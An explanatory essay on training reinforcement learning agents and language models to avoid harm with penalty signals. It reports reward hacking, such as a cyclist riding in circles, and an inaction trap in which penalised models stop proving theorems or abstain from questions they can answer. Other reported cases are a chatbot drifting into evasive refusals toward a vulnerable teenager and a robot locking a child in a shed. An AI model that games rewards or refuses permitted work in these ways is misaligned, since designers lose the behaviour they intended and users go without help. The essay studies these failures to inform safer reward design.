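# Can an agent learn to protect the vulnerable from penalties alone?

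## What does the claim say, and what is a penalty signal?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent chooses actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. Designers usually give a positive number, called a task reward, for doing the job well. They can also give a negative number, called a penalty, when something goes wrong. According to one proposal for making AI systems safe, an agent will learn to protect vulnerable parties if designers penalise it whenever one comes to harm. A vulnerable party is a person, an animal or another agent that the agent can harm and that cannot easily protect itself. In the strictest form of the proposal, designers use only penalties, so the agent never receives a positive number and the best total it can reach is zero.

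Researchers usually try to make such agents behave ethically by adjusting the numbers. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed research published before January 2024 and listed 22 papers that changed the reward function, the rule that assigns the numbers. Only eight changed the agent's rule for choosing actions. In the larger group, an ethical choice is meant to bring a higher reward, or a smaller penalty, than an unethical one.

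### Restraint, protection and care

"The agent learns to protect the vulnerable" can mean several things, and evidence for one may be poor evidence for another. The least demanding reading is restraint, where the agent stops doing harm itself, as when a delivery robot steers around a child on the pavement. Protection is more demanding because the robot must act at some cost to prevent harm it did not cause, for instance by leaving its route to block a cart rolling towards the child. On the most demanding reading, the agent comes to care, meaning that it pursues the child's welfare as an end in itself. A caring robot and a merely well-trained one may behave identically throughout training, but they would differ in situations where no penalty could follow.

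Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics combines restraint and protection by forbidding a robot either to harm a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, use the law to show why fixed rules for machines are hard to write. One reason they give is that "harm" means different things in different environments, and no one has yet found a general definition for robots. Penalties have the same problem, because a person or program has to recognise that harm has occurred before issuing the negative number.

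Researchers disagree about whether training signals can produce care. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, treat making powerful AI systems care about human welfare as a technically straightforward problem, already solved in broad outline. Silver has described a system that takes people's distress and happiness as feedback and changes course when it begins to cause distress. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, strongly disagrees that anyone has such a solution. Much depends on what the agent ends up pursuing, since it could reduce the distress signals it receives by helping people or by interfering with the signals.

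### Reinforcement learning on fifteen squares

A robot moves on a floor of three rows with five squares each. It starts at the left end of the middle row and has to reach a shelf at the right end. A child sits in the middle square of that row, and the robot hurts the child if it drives through that square.

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, here the robot's position. An *action* is a move of one square. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, which may involve chance. After each action, the robot enters a new state and the reward function gives a number that is positive, negative or zero. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

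Training aims at the highest total over a whole run, not the highest next number. This total is the *return*:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the number after the first action, r₂ the number after the second, and so on. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later numbers. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons to use it. With γ below 1, the return stays finite even if the interaction never ends, and the agent generally reaches its goals sooner because early rewards count for more. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state.

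Suppose reaching the shelf earns a reward of 10 and γ is 0.9. The straight route takes four moves and returns 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29. The route around the child takes six and returns 10 × 0.9⁵, or 5.90. With no penalty, the optimal policy drives through the child. The calculation represents the child only through a penalty for entering the child's square. A penalty of 1 falls on the second move, so it lowers the straight route's return by 0.9 to 6.39, and the robot still drives through the child. A penalty of 2 lowers the return to 5.49, which makes the detour optimal.

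The robot starts without these figures. It keeps a running estimate of the return that follows each action in each state, mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another to improve its estimates.

A published gridworld shows how far restraint can lie from doing good. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, had an agent travel to work along a path blocked by rubbish. It could throw the rubbish aside, perhaps hitting another agent, or carry it to a bin, which took longer. Arriving earned 20 and every other step cost 1. On top of this came an ethical signal of −1 for hitting the other agent and +1 for using the bin, multiplied by an adjustable weight. Three policies could be optimal, depending on the weight:

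| Weight on the ethical signal | Optimal policy | Return from the journey alone |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5.2 | Throws the rubbish without regard to the other agent | 4.67 |
| 5.2 to 7 | Never hits the other agent | 1.43 |
| Above 7 | Carries the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 |

The last two policies never incur the penalty for hitting, and the one that only avoids hitting earns more reward from the journey. So without the bonus for using the bin, no penalty for hitting, however large, could make the trip to the bin worthwhile. A penalty for leaving the rubbish might, and the scheme of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues does allow penalties for neglected duties. A designer has the same choice with harm to others, and can use an act penalty, for harm the agent itself does, or an outcome penalty, for harm from any cause.

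### When the minus sign matters

In a task of fixed length, penalizing harmful steps is equivalent to rewarding harmless ones. Suppose every episode, meaning one run from start to finish, lasts exactly T steps. In an episode with h harmful steps, a signal of −1 for each harmful step totals −h, and a signal of +1 for each harmless step totals T − h. The totals differ by T, which is the same for every policy, so both signals rank policies in the same order and have the same optimal ones. Discounting changes the size of the difference, but it is still the same for every policy, so the two rankings still agree.

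Two reward signals that rank policies in the same order can still differ in how easy they are to learn from. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) studied tasks that continue without end and found that standard discounted methods performed much worse when every reward was shifted by a constant. Methods that first subtract the average reward were unaffected. A designer may therefore have practical reasons to prefer one signal over the other, even though a perfect learner would learn the same policy from either.

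The equivalence does not hold when the agent can end the episode. Suppose the robot is in a crowded room with a door, and each step among the people has a one-in-ten chance of hurting someone, however the robot steers. Leaving through the door ends the episode.

| Robot's choice | Expected harmful steps | Total at −1 per harmful step | Total at +1 per harmless step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
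| Stay 10 steps | 1 | −1 | +9 |
| Stay 20 steps | 2 | −2 | +18 |

The robot does best under penalties by leaving at once, but under rewards by staying as long as it can, which hurts more people. Neither policy counts as protection. Even if the robot could move through the crowd without risk, penalties would give it no reason to stay, because staying for an hour without hurting anyone and leaving at once would both score zero.

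*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) explains that adding a constant c to the reward at every step changes the undiscounted return by c times the number of steps. This keeps the ranking of policies the same if all possible runs from a given state have the same length, but may change it if the lengths vary. The paper's example is a grid in which the agent loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal. Changing the −1 to +1 makes every optimal policy avoid the goal.

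Their experiments with human volunteers used a richer delivery task that happens to include a vulnerable party. Reaching the destination ends the episode with +50, hitting a sheep ends it with −50, and each step on an ordinary stretch of road scores −1. An agent with no route to the destination would score higher by hitting a sheep immediately than by driving around for more than fifty further steps, because the collision stops the step penalties.

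Other researchers have also met this effect, and some have built tests for it. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes one with just three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and finish early. Every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with a built-in bias towards stopping or continuing will do well on one version and badly on the other. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found a similar trap in the control of a simulated pendulum, where negative rewards made ending the episode early look like a good solution. It argued that earlier work had underemphasized this danger. Designers sometimes want early stopping, however. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) deliberately used only negative rewards for a landing task, because ending an episode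 in that task generally meant landing successfully.

The asymmetry comes from the convention that a finished episode enters a state that it never leaves and that gives a signal of zero at every step. Zero is the best signal available when the agent receives only penalties, but the worst when it is rewarded for harmless steps.

### Reward shaping and the 1999 theorem

Designers often add extra numbers to a task's own reward to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping. It can go wrong in much the same way. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 per move and gains 100 at its goal. If the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction, a forward move nets +2, while a backward move still loses 1. The bicycle then gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this for ever. In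 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported this kind of failure in an experiment. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards its goal without penalising it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. For a move from s to a new state s′, add

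F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The same policies are optimal with or without this addition, because its intermediate terms cancel. Over n steps from s₀ to sₙ, the additions sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). In an endless task with discounting and bounded potentials, the first term goes to zero. The second depends only on the starting state, so it shifts the value of every policy from a given start equally. In the bicycle example, the fix is to subtract 3 for each backward move as well as adding 3 for each forward one, so that riding in a circle gains nothing.

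In an endless discounted task, a constant shift is a special case, because adding c to every step's reward is the same as giving every state the potential −c/(1 − γ). When episodes can end, the theorem requires the final state to have potential zero, and a constant potential does not meet that condition. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes more generally that when episodes end in states with different potentials, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) depends on where the agent finishes and can change the optimal policy.

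Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the task, any change outside this family may make a bad policy optimal, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*, later characterised all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

A harm penalty is meant to change which policy is best, so it falls outside the guarantee. On the fifteen squares, the guarantee would cover a penalty created by giving the child's square a potential of −2 and every other square a potential of zero. But the robot would then lose reward on entering the square and regain an equal amount, after discounting, on leaving, so the penalty would not deter it. When a penalty does deter the robot, the theorem does not limit what else changes in the best policy. The robot might take the detour, or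 it might equally never leave its starting square, an outcome known as the inaction trap. The designer has to work out which will happen in each task.

### How language models receive such signals

Developers train language models with the same machinery. The text so far is the state, the model's continuation is the action, and the model itself is the policy. In the method that spread between 2019 and 2022, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers and pick the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r such that

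probability that people prefer A to B = logistic(r_A − r_B),

where the logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Tennant and colleagues place this method at the fully learned end of a scale that has hard-coded rules at the other end. Constitutional AI, which puts explicit written principles into the training process, sits in between.

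The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scoring a harmful answer −5 and a harmless one −3 is equivalent to scoring them 2 and 4. A "penalty" for a harmful answer is therefore a lower score than the alternatives receive, and the comparisons do not determine where zero lies. This caused no problems in the best-known applications because, as Knox and colleagues note, developers treated each comparison as a single step, so the length never varied.

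The lack of a fixed zero does matter for a model that works through a task in many steps and decides when to stop. The same human comparisons can fit a reward model that gives every further step a negative reward, which would tend to make the trained model quit early, or one that gives every further step a positive reward, which would tend to make it drag the task out. In grid tasks of varying length, Knox and colleagues found that the standard method performed catastrophically poorly until they corrected for this. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to include the steps after the end of the task in the training data and fix their reward at zero.

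## What does an agent do when penalties are all it has?

If an agent receives only penalties and at least one policy never incurs any, the optimal policies are exactly those that never incur a penalty. Every reward is zero or negative, and discounting never changes a reward's sign, so no run can total more than zero. A policy that never incurs a penalty totals zero on every run, so zero is the highest average return available. A policy that incurs a penalty on even a few runs averages less than zero, because no run scores above zero to make up the loss. If standing still brings no penalty, it is an optimal policy.

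If we remove the reward of 10 for reaching the shelf from the fifteen squares but keep the penalty of 2 for driving through the child's square, the straight route returns −1.8, while the detour and never moving both return zero. The proof doesn't determine which of those two the agent chooses, so a slight penalty for each move or a slight risk of an accident can decide it.

Risk matters most when the agent could help. Suppose a cart is rolling towards the child and the robot can block it, with a 1 in 100 chance of bumping the child itself. Under an act penalty of 2, blocking the cart has an expected return of about −0.02 and watching returns zero, so the optimal policy is to watch. Under an outcome penalty, the robot also loses 2 when the cart hits the child, so watching no longer guarantees a return of zero. If every available policy incurs some penalty, the optimal policy is the one with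 the smallest expected loss, which may or may not involve acting.

The way agents learn makes a harmless routine harder to leave. A robot that always stays in its corner, for example, receives zero after every action. Its estimates already match what it receives, so they stop changing, and nothing in the signal gives it a reason to leave.

### Theorem proving with penalties and no reward

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) produced this trap in a language model. They trained a model with 30 billion parameters to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and compared five training signals over three runs each. One signal was purely a penalty. The model lost points for each step that produced an error and gained nothing for finishing a proof. Its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs, since a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. The three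 signals without any penalty kept working in every run. The fifth signal combined the penalty with credit for progress. It collapsed in two runs and reached full success in the third, so adding a positive signal made it possible to escape the trap, but not reliably. Results at this scale varied a good deal, and Li and Shi are more confident about which signals kept working than about the exact figures.

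The researchers had a practical reason for wanting penalties to work. Li's company, Pine AI, offers an assistant that makes phone calls for its customers, and it must follow rules that aren't part of the task itself, such as not calling people outside business hours. Rewarding success cannot teach the assistant those rules, because breaking them often makes success easier.

Their method therefore uses two channels. The first is an ordinary reward for completing the task. In the second, a fixed program checks each action against a list of rules, subtracts points from any action that breaks one, and adds points when the agent does something a rule requires. Training scales the two channels separately so that the large reward for success does not outweigh the smaller rewards and penalties from the rules.

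The second channel can also help the agent learn when every attempt at a task fails. The training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Without a penalty, failed attempts all get the same score and the agent learns nothing. A penalty lowers the scores of the attempts that deleted someone's files, so the scores differ and the agent can still learn.

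Li and Shi tried the method on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a real computer system. The penalty fell on destructive commands, such as deleting a database. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, five times under each signal:

| Average over five runs | Reward and penalty | Reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Task success | 0.097 | 0.122 |
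| Productive actions per episode | About 13 | About 4 |

In the terms used earlier, the model learned restraint. Violations fell almost sixfold even though it took about three times as many productive actions, so inactivity doesn't explain the drop. The difference in task success between the two models was smaller than the variation between runs. But both models failed about nine tasks in ten, so a penalty had little room to lower success, and Li and Shi acknowledge that the method still needs to be tested on a model that can do the tasks. They also wrote the rules by hand.

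From these experiments they draw four design rules.

- Penalise specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress: "penalize *commission*, never omission". If each unproductive step costs points, the cheapest course is to take no steps.
- Keep the reward for the outcome as the main reason to act, and never train on a penalty alone.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct action. Without the credit, models learned to comply more slowly and less steadily.
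- Make sure the agent can find the correct action early in training, and choose a target that it cannot game.

The first rule is awkward for anyone who wants an agent to protect others, because failing to help is an omission. Li and Shi's reasoning is sound for penalties that an agent can avoid by doing nothing, but it does not cover a penalty that an idle agent also receives when somebody comes to harm.

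The fourth rule is based on a task in which the model had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The model never read the access file on its own, so it never received credit for reading it, and every method that relied on reward alone ended with zero success. One worked demonstration raised success on new examples to 100%. A robot that never happens to step in front of a cart would likewise never receive the credit for doing so, however large that credit was.

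The results also depend on what issues the penalty. In a customer-service test with a smaller model, Li and Shi compared the fixed rules with a copy of the model acting as judge. The judge caught every violation but raised false alarms about 6% of the time. Violations fell to 0.38 per episode under the fixed rules but stayed at 0.94 under the judge, where the model completed no tasks.

### When a reward is not enough to prevent the trap

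If the agent also gets a reward for the task, the proof no longer holds, because some policies now have a total reward above zero. But the reward may still not be enough to get the agent to move. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sent the agent back to the start, and reaching the goal earned a reward of 1. With no penalty, agents with six different kinds of network succeeded in 6% to 20% of episodes.

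The researchers then subtracted 1/128 of a point for each step off the path. A perfect agent never leaves the path, so the best policy was the same as before. Even an agent that strayed on all 128 steps of an episode would lose only 1 point. The success rate fell to zero for all six networks in all ten runs. The agents still moved at random, but only on squares they had found to be safe, until time ran out.

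A small bonus for visiting new squares restored learning in the five networks that had a memory, and the best two reached success rates between 55% and 59%. In one version, the bonus was only 0.3 times the size of the penalty, so it cannot have worked by outweighing the penalty. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that it broke the stagnation. In a second environment, which had no comparable safe place to settle, a similar penalty caused no collapse. The inaction trap therefore depends on the environment as well as the signal, and an agent can fall into it even when doing nothing is far from optimal.

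### Rewarding a model for knowing when to stay silent

Sometimes a designer wants an agent to do nothing, but only when that is the right choice. For example, a doctor's assistant that is unsure of a dose should say so. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) trained language models to do this with a method called Reinforced Hesitation. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −λ, where λ is a penalty the designer chooses.

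If the model is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ.

The average score for answering, p − (1 − p)λ, exceeds the zero for abstaining when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ at 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with λ at 10, when it is more than 91% sure. Without the reward for a correct answer, the average becomes −(1 − p)λ, which is never above zero. A model trained that way would gain nothing by answering even if it were certain, which matches the result of the proof.

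The main experiment used a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. A third of the puzzles were hard.

| Penalty λ | Confidence needed | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Answered almost everything and got about 15% wrong |
| 1 | 0.50 | Abstained on about 60% of hard puzzles and 10% of easier ones; under 2% wrong |
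| 10 | 0.91 | Abstained on over 95% of hard puzzles and about 10% of easier ones; under 1% wrong |
| 20 | 0.95 | Abstained on everything |

On competition mathematics, with a somewhat larger model, raising the penalty λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model declined to answer about a third of the problems. Telling a model about the penalty had much less effect than training with it. Mohamadi and colleagues told eleven leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, and the models typically still abstained less than 1% of the time.

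The last row of the table shows a failure of learning, though it looks like a sensible response to a severe penalty. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the model trained at λ = 10 by the harsher rule of λ = 20, it averaged 0.559 points per puzzle, because it made so few mistakes on the puzzles it chose to answer. The model trained at λ = 20 averaged zero. A model of the same kind had learned a better policy, so the size of the penalty alone does not explain the silence here.

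Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, propose a mechanism for this sort of collapse. If the model's probability of answering is a logistic function of some score v, training changes v in proportion to the function's slope, which is the probability of answering times the probability of abstaining. When the model is equally likely to answer or abstain, the slope is 0.25. When it answers 0.8% of the time, the slope is about 0.008, so the same reward moves v only about a thirtieth as far. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues show that the same slope multiplies this pull, so it weakens along with the effect of the reward and can't be relied on to prevent the collapse.

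That explains why a silent model stays silent. It first becomes silent if answering every question would lose points on average and if its tendency to answer is partly shared between questions. Penalties on the hard questions then make it less likely to answer the easy ones too.

In their experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters at first answered nearly all of a set of easy questions. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to below 0.008. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the answers. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering the easy ones. In the original run, the average reward climbed towards zero, which a developer watching it might have taken for progress.

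A model with 7 billion parameters collapsed just as fast but began answering again after more than 6,000 steps. The λ = 10 model on the logic puzzles had also abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 before it recovered. The two recoveries look alike, though nobody has shown that they have the same cause.

Che and colleagues propose to fix the collapse by training the model without the option to abstain. The model must answer every question and state its confidence, and training rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence. Once the model is in use, a separate rule withholds answers below a chosen confidence. With this method, the larger model answered 98% of questions, with 94% accuracy. The experiments used short factual questions and mixtures designed to meet the conditions for collapse, so they show that collapse can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.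 An agent that is good at simple rescues and clumsy at difficult ones might give up both for the same reason, but this is an extrapolation from quiz questions.

An agent may also give up before practice has made it competent. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied models that could take a guaranteed payment b or make an attempt that paid r if a checker accepted it. No run collapsed when p × r was greater than b, where p is the model's initial success rate. When p × r was below b, the model tended to stop making attempts unless it improved quickly enough. On one set of logic problems, with p × r at 95% of b, attempts dwindled in all four runs and then recovered as the model got better. The researchers repeated the test with payments made at random, at the same average rate, so that improvement earned nothing extra, and all four runs collapsed.

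Their remedy is to reward attempts generously at first and reduce the reward once the model has become skilled. This cannot work with penalties alone, because abstaining and succeeding both score zero. Practice can bring the expected loss from trying closer to zero, but it can never make trying better than abstaining.

### The case for penalties alone

Other work, however, has trained language models well with penalties alone. In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) argues for this approach on theoretical grounds. People's idea of a better answer depends on who is asking and why, and no list could capture it. Models trained on such preferences learn superficial substitutes, such as agreeing with the user. Errors are easier to define, because an answer either invents a citation or does not. Each prohibition rules out some possible answers, and Cheng expects almost any answer left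 after enough prohibitions to be acceptable. The paper presents no new experiments. One difficulty is that an empty reply satisfies every prohibition of this kind, since it invents no citations, reveals no secrets and contradicts no facts.

The experimental evidence is stronger. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt each of 7,500 mathematics problems eight times and trained it only on the wrong attempts, each scored −1. The share of test problems it answered correctly on the first try rose from 63.2% to 75.7%. A standard method that used both right and wrong attempts reached 76.6%, and training on right attempts alone reached 74.1%. Penalties also preserved the variety of the model's answers. Given 256 tries at each problem, the model trained on wrong attempts solved 96.9% of them, the same share as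 before training, while the model trained on right attempts solved 91.2%.

In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found that during one phase of training on multiple-choice questions, each wrong example improved the model much more than a right one did. Plausible near-misses had the greatest influence.

The zero-total proof still holds in these mathematics experiments, but its conclusion about inaction does not, because the marking scheme gave −1 to anything other than the correct answer. A blank page or a refusal would have received the same penalty as a mistake, so only a correct answer could avoid one. Since the probabilities of right and wrong answers to a problem add up to 1, lowering the total probability of wrong answers is the same goal as raising the total for right ones. The differences that Zhu and colleagues measured must therefore come from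 how training is done in practice, with a few sampled answers and a limit on the size of each update.

### Where the probability goes

Lowering the probability of one response must raise the probability of something else. A language model gives each possible continuation a score z and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …).

Zhu and colleagues worked out what happens to the scores when training penalises a response y. They did so for single tokens, the fragments of words from which a model builds its text, but the same algebra applies to a choice between whole responses:

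- the score of y falls in proportion to p_y(1 − p_y);
- the score of every other response v rises in proportion to p_y p_v.

The second line means that a response gains in proportion to how likely it already was. The penalty carries no information about which alternative is better, so the model shifts toward the responses it already favored.

Suppose a teenager asks a chatbot how to lose ten kilos in a week. The model has three possible responses. The harmful one is a starvation diet, the evasive one is a refusal to discuss the subject, and the helpful one explains the danger and suggests whom to talk to. Training penalises only the harmful response. Model A starts out inclined to evade and model B to help:

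| | Harmful | Evasive | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A at the start | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Model A after one large step | 40% | 50% | 11% |
| Model A when harm is down to 1% | 1% | 96% | 3% |
| Model B at the start | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Model B after one large step | 40% | 11% | 50% |
| Model B when harm is down to 1% | 1% | 3% | 96% |

In the first step for model A, the harmful score falls by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the evasive score rises by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and the helpful score rises by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The last row for each model comes from repeating the calculation in small steps. Model A's helpful response becomes slightly more likely at first and then less likely, because the evasive score rises more at every step. Both models received the same penalty for the same offence and almost stopped giving harmful advice, but model A became useless to the teenager while the other model became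 useful.

The imbalance grows when training penalises responses that the model would rarely have given. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which the probability taken from an unlikely response, along with some from other unlikely responses, moves to whichever response was already the most likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced the effect without a language model and attributes it to softmax. Developers who train on a fixed collection of bad answers, written by people or by other models, are more exposed to this effect than Zhu and colleagues, whose model produced its own mistakes.

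The good results have limits. Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which were already strong at mathematics, and describe the training as refining what a model knows. Performance declined after hundreds of steps with penalties alone. Adding back the correct attempts at a tenth of their usual weight prevented the decline and raised the score to 76.6%. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) reports two runs with identical settings in which penalties dominated the signal; one stayed fairly stable and the other collapsed after about 78 steps. For questions with no single correct answer, *EAPO* (2026) reports that training on only good or only bad samples made models worse, although giving bad samples more weight than good ones helped up to a point.

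A designer could fix model A by also penalising the evasive response. Helping would then be the only unpenalised response, as the correct answer was in the mathematics experiments. But someone has to recognise evasion to penalise it, and a refusal that fails the teenager may be the right reply to another person. Cheng concedes that helpfulness may be hard to define through prohibitions, and would leave it to training on positive preferences.

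## Can a penalty make an agent come to someone's aid?

A robot that stands still while someone comes to harm is like a chatbot that evades a question. Whether a penalty will make the robot act depends on which events trigger the penalty.

Suppose a child is playing alone beside a garden pond and will fall in with probability 0.3. A robot working nearby can save the child only if it is already at the water's edge, so it has to stop work and go there before it knows whether the child will fall. The robot loses 1 by doing so, and a rescue from there always succeeds. The penalty is 10.

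As with the rolling cart, an act penalty gives the robot no reason to help, because staying at work totals 0 and going to the pond totals −1. Under an outcome penalty, staying at work has an expected total of 0.3 × −10, or −3, while going to the pond still totals −1, so the robot goes.

The outcome penalty therefore produces protective behaviour without any positive reward. But suppose the robot can also lock the child in a shed, at a cost of 0.5:

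| Robot's choice | Expected total under the act penalty | Expected total under the outcome penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps working | 0 | −3 |
| Guards the pond | −1 | −1 |
| Locks the child in the shed | −0.5, or −10.5 if this counts as harm | −0.5 |

Under the outcome penalty, the robot locks the child in the shed. A larger penalty would make no difference, because guarding the child and locking the child up both avoid it completely, and locking the child up takes less effort. The designer could add a penalty for locking children up, but the robot might then frighten the child out of the garden instead, and the designer would have to think of that too.

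Penalties on acts more often fail by stopping the agent. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) mentions self-driving cars in Boston that developers had programmed not to run into obstacles. The cars stopped when seagulls stood in the road. The developers later added the knowledge that a car can edge forward to startle the birds and then drive on.

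### Harm compared with what?

An outcome penalty does not require judging what caused an accident. If the robot could not have influenced the accident, it lowers every policy's expected total reward equally, so the best policy stays the same.

An act penalty does require such a judgement, because someone has to compare what happened with a baseline to decide whether the robot harmed the child. If the child falls in while the robot is working, the robot has done no harm compared with a garden that has no robot, but a great deal compared with one in which it kept watch as its owner had asked.

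Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, put this comparison into a formula. They build on a widely accepted philosophical account, in which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Let U measure how well off the person is. The harm done by an action is then

h = average of max(0, U after the default action − U after the actual action).

The designer chooses the default action. The average is over the outcomes the default might have led to in the same circumstances. Taking the maximum with zero prevents good luck in one case from cancelling harm in another.

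Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive, so a penalty for each death would not distinguish between them. But compared with no treatment, the first harms nobody, while half of the 20% killed by the second would have lived, so its expected harm is 0.1. This difference in harm, as the formula measures it, explains why doctors prefer the first treatment.

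Richens and colleagues define benefit as the mirror image of harm and prove that an action's gain in expected welfare over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Both treatments gain 0.3 (0.3 − 0 for the first, 0.4 − 0.1 for the second), so an agent that maximises welfare alone is indifferent between them. They propose maximising U − λh instead, where λ sets how much extra benefit is needed to justify each unit of harm. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose somewhat below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the effect of treatment by only 2%.

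An agent that maximises U − λh has a reason to help people, because helping raises U. If a designer drops U and keeps only the penalty, that reason disappears. The formula measures harm by comparing an action with the default action, so the default action causes no harm by definition. An agent whose default is to do nothing can therefore fall into the inaction trap again.

The choice of default also determines when failing to help counts as harm. If Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs, she fails to benefit him but does not harm him, because nobody expected her to give them. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, so keeping them harms him. Richens and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a patient who dies untreated. A doctor has harmed the patient if clinical guidelines required treatment, but a passer-by with no duty of care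 has not, even if we think badly of him.

The same reasoning applies at the pond. Let U be 1 if the child is safe and free, 0 if it comes to harm in the water, and 0.9 if it is locked in the shed. The robot loses 10 for each unit of harm, plus its own costs:

| Robot's choice | Expected total if the default is to keep working | Expected total if the default is to guard the pond |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps working | 0 | −3 |
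| Guards the pond | −1 | −1 |
| Locks the child in the shed | −1.2 | −1.5 |

With guarding as the default, the robot guards the pond and does not use the shed. This works only because the designer has assigned a number to how bad the shed is for the child. If that number were below 0.05, the robot would use the shed again. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default and leave that choice to whoever applies the formula.

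They also describe a financial version of the shed example. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return that averages $100 but varies widely. Her AI assistant can enlarge the investment up to twenty times, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies the investment by twenty, which also multiplies any loss by twenty. An assistant that also subtracts a penalty for variability never makes the $10 trade. Once its aversion to risk passes a low threshold, it shrinks or cancels the investment, because it treats the market's swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that subtracts counterfactual harm never lowers Alice's expected return.

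Richens and colleagues prove a theorem about ordinary training signals, including most penalties, that depend only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Under mild conditions, the environment can always change in a way that makes the best policy needlessly harmful, even if the agent retrains afterwards. Harm is needless when another action would have served the person at least as well with less harm. The theorem does not show how likely such a change is, so a penalty may still work well in the environment its designer tuned it for.

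A counterfactual definition of harm avoids this problem but requires a causal model, because nobody can observe both what happened and what would have happened otherwise. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies this definition to software that narrows down an expert's options. The software can do harm only in cases that the expert would have judged correctly without it. Under certain assumptions, ordinary records are enough to estimate its average harm, or at least to bound it.

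### Agents that interfere and agents that undo

Much of the work on baselines began with vases. A robot carrying a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, and a designer cannot list every such object in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied penalties on change in general. At each step the agent receives

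task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state),

where d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline and β sets the weight of the penalty. They compared three baselines:

| Baseline | What the penalty compares the present with | Bad behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Blocks what other parties are doing |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | Undoes its own rescue |
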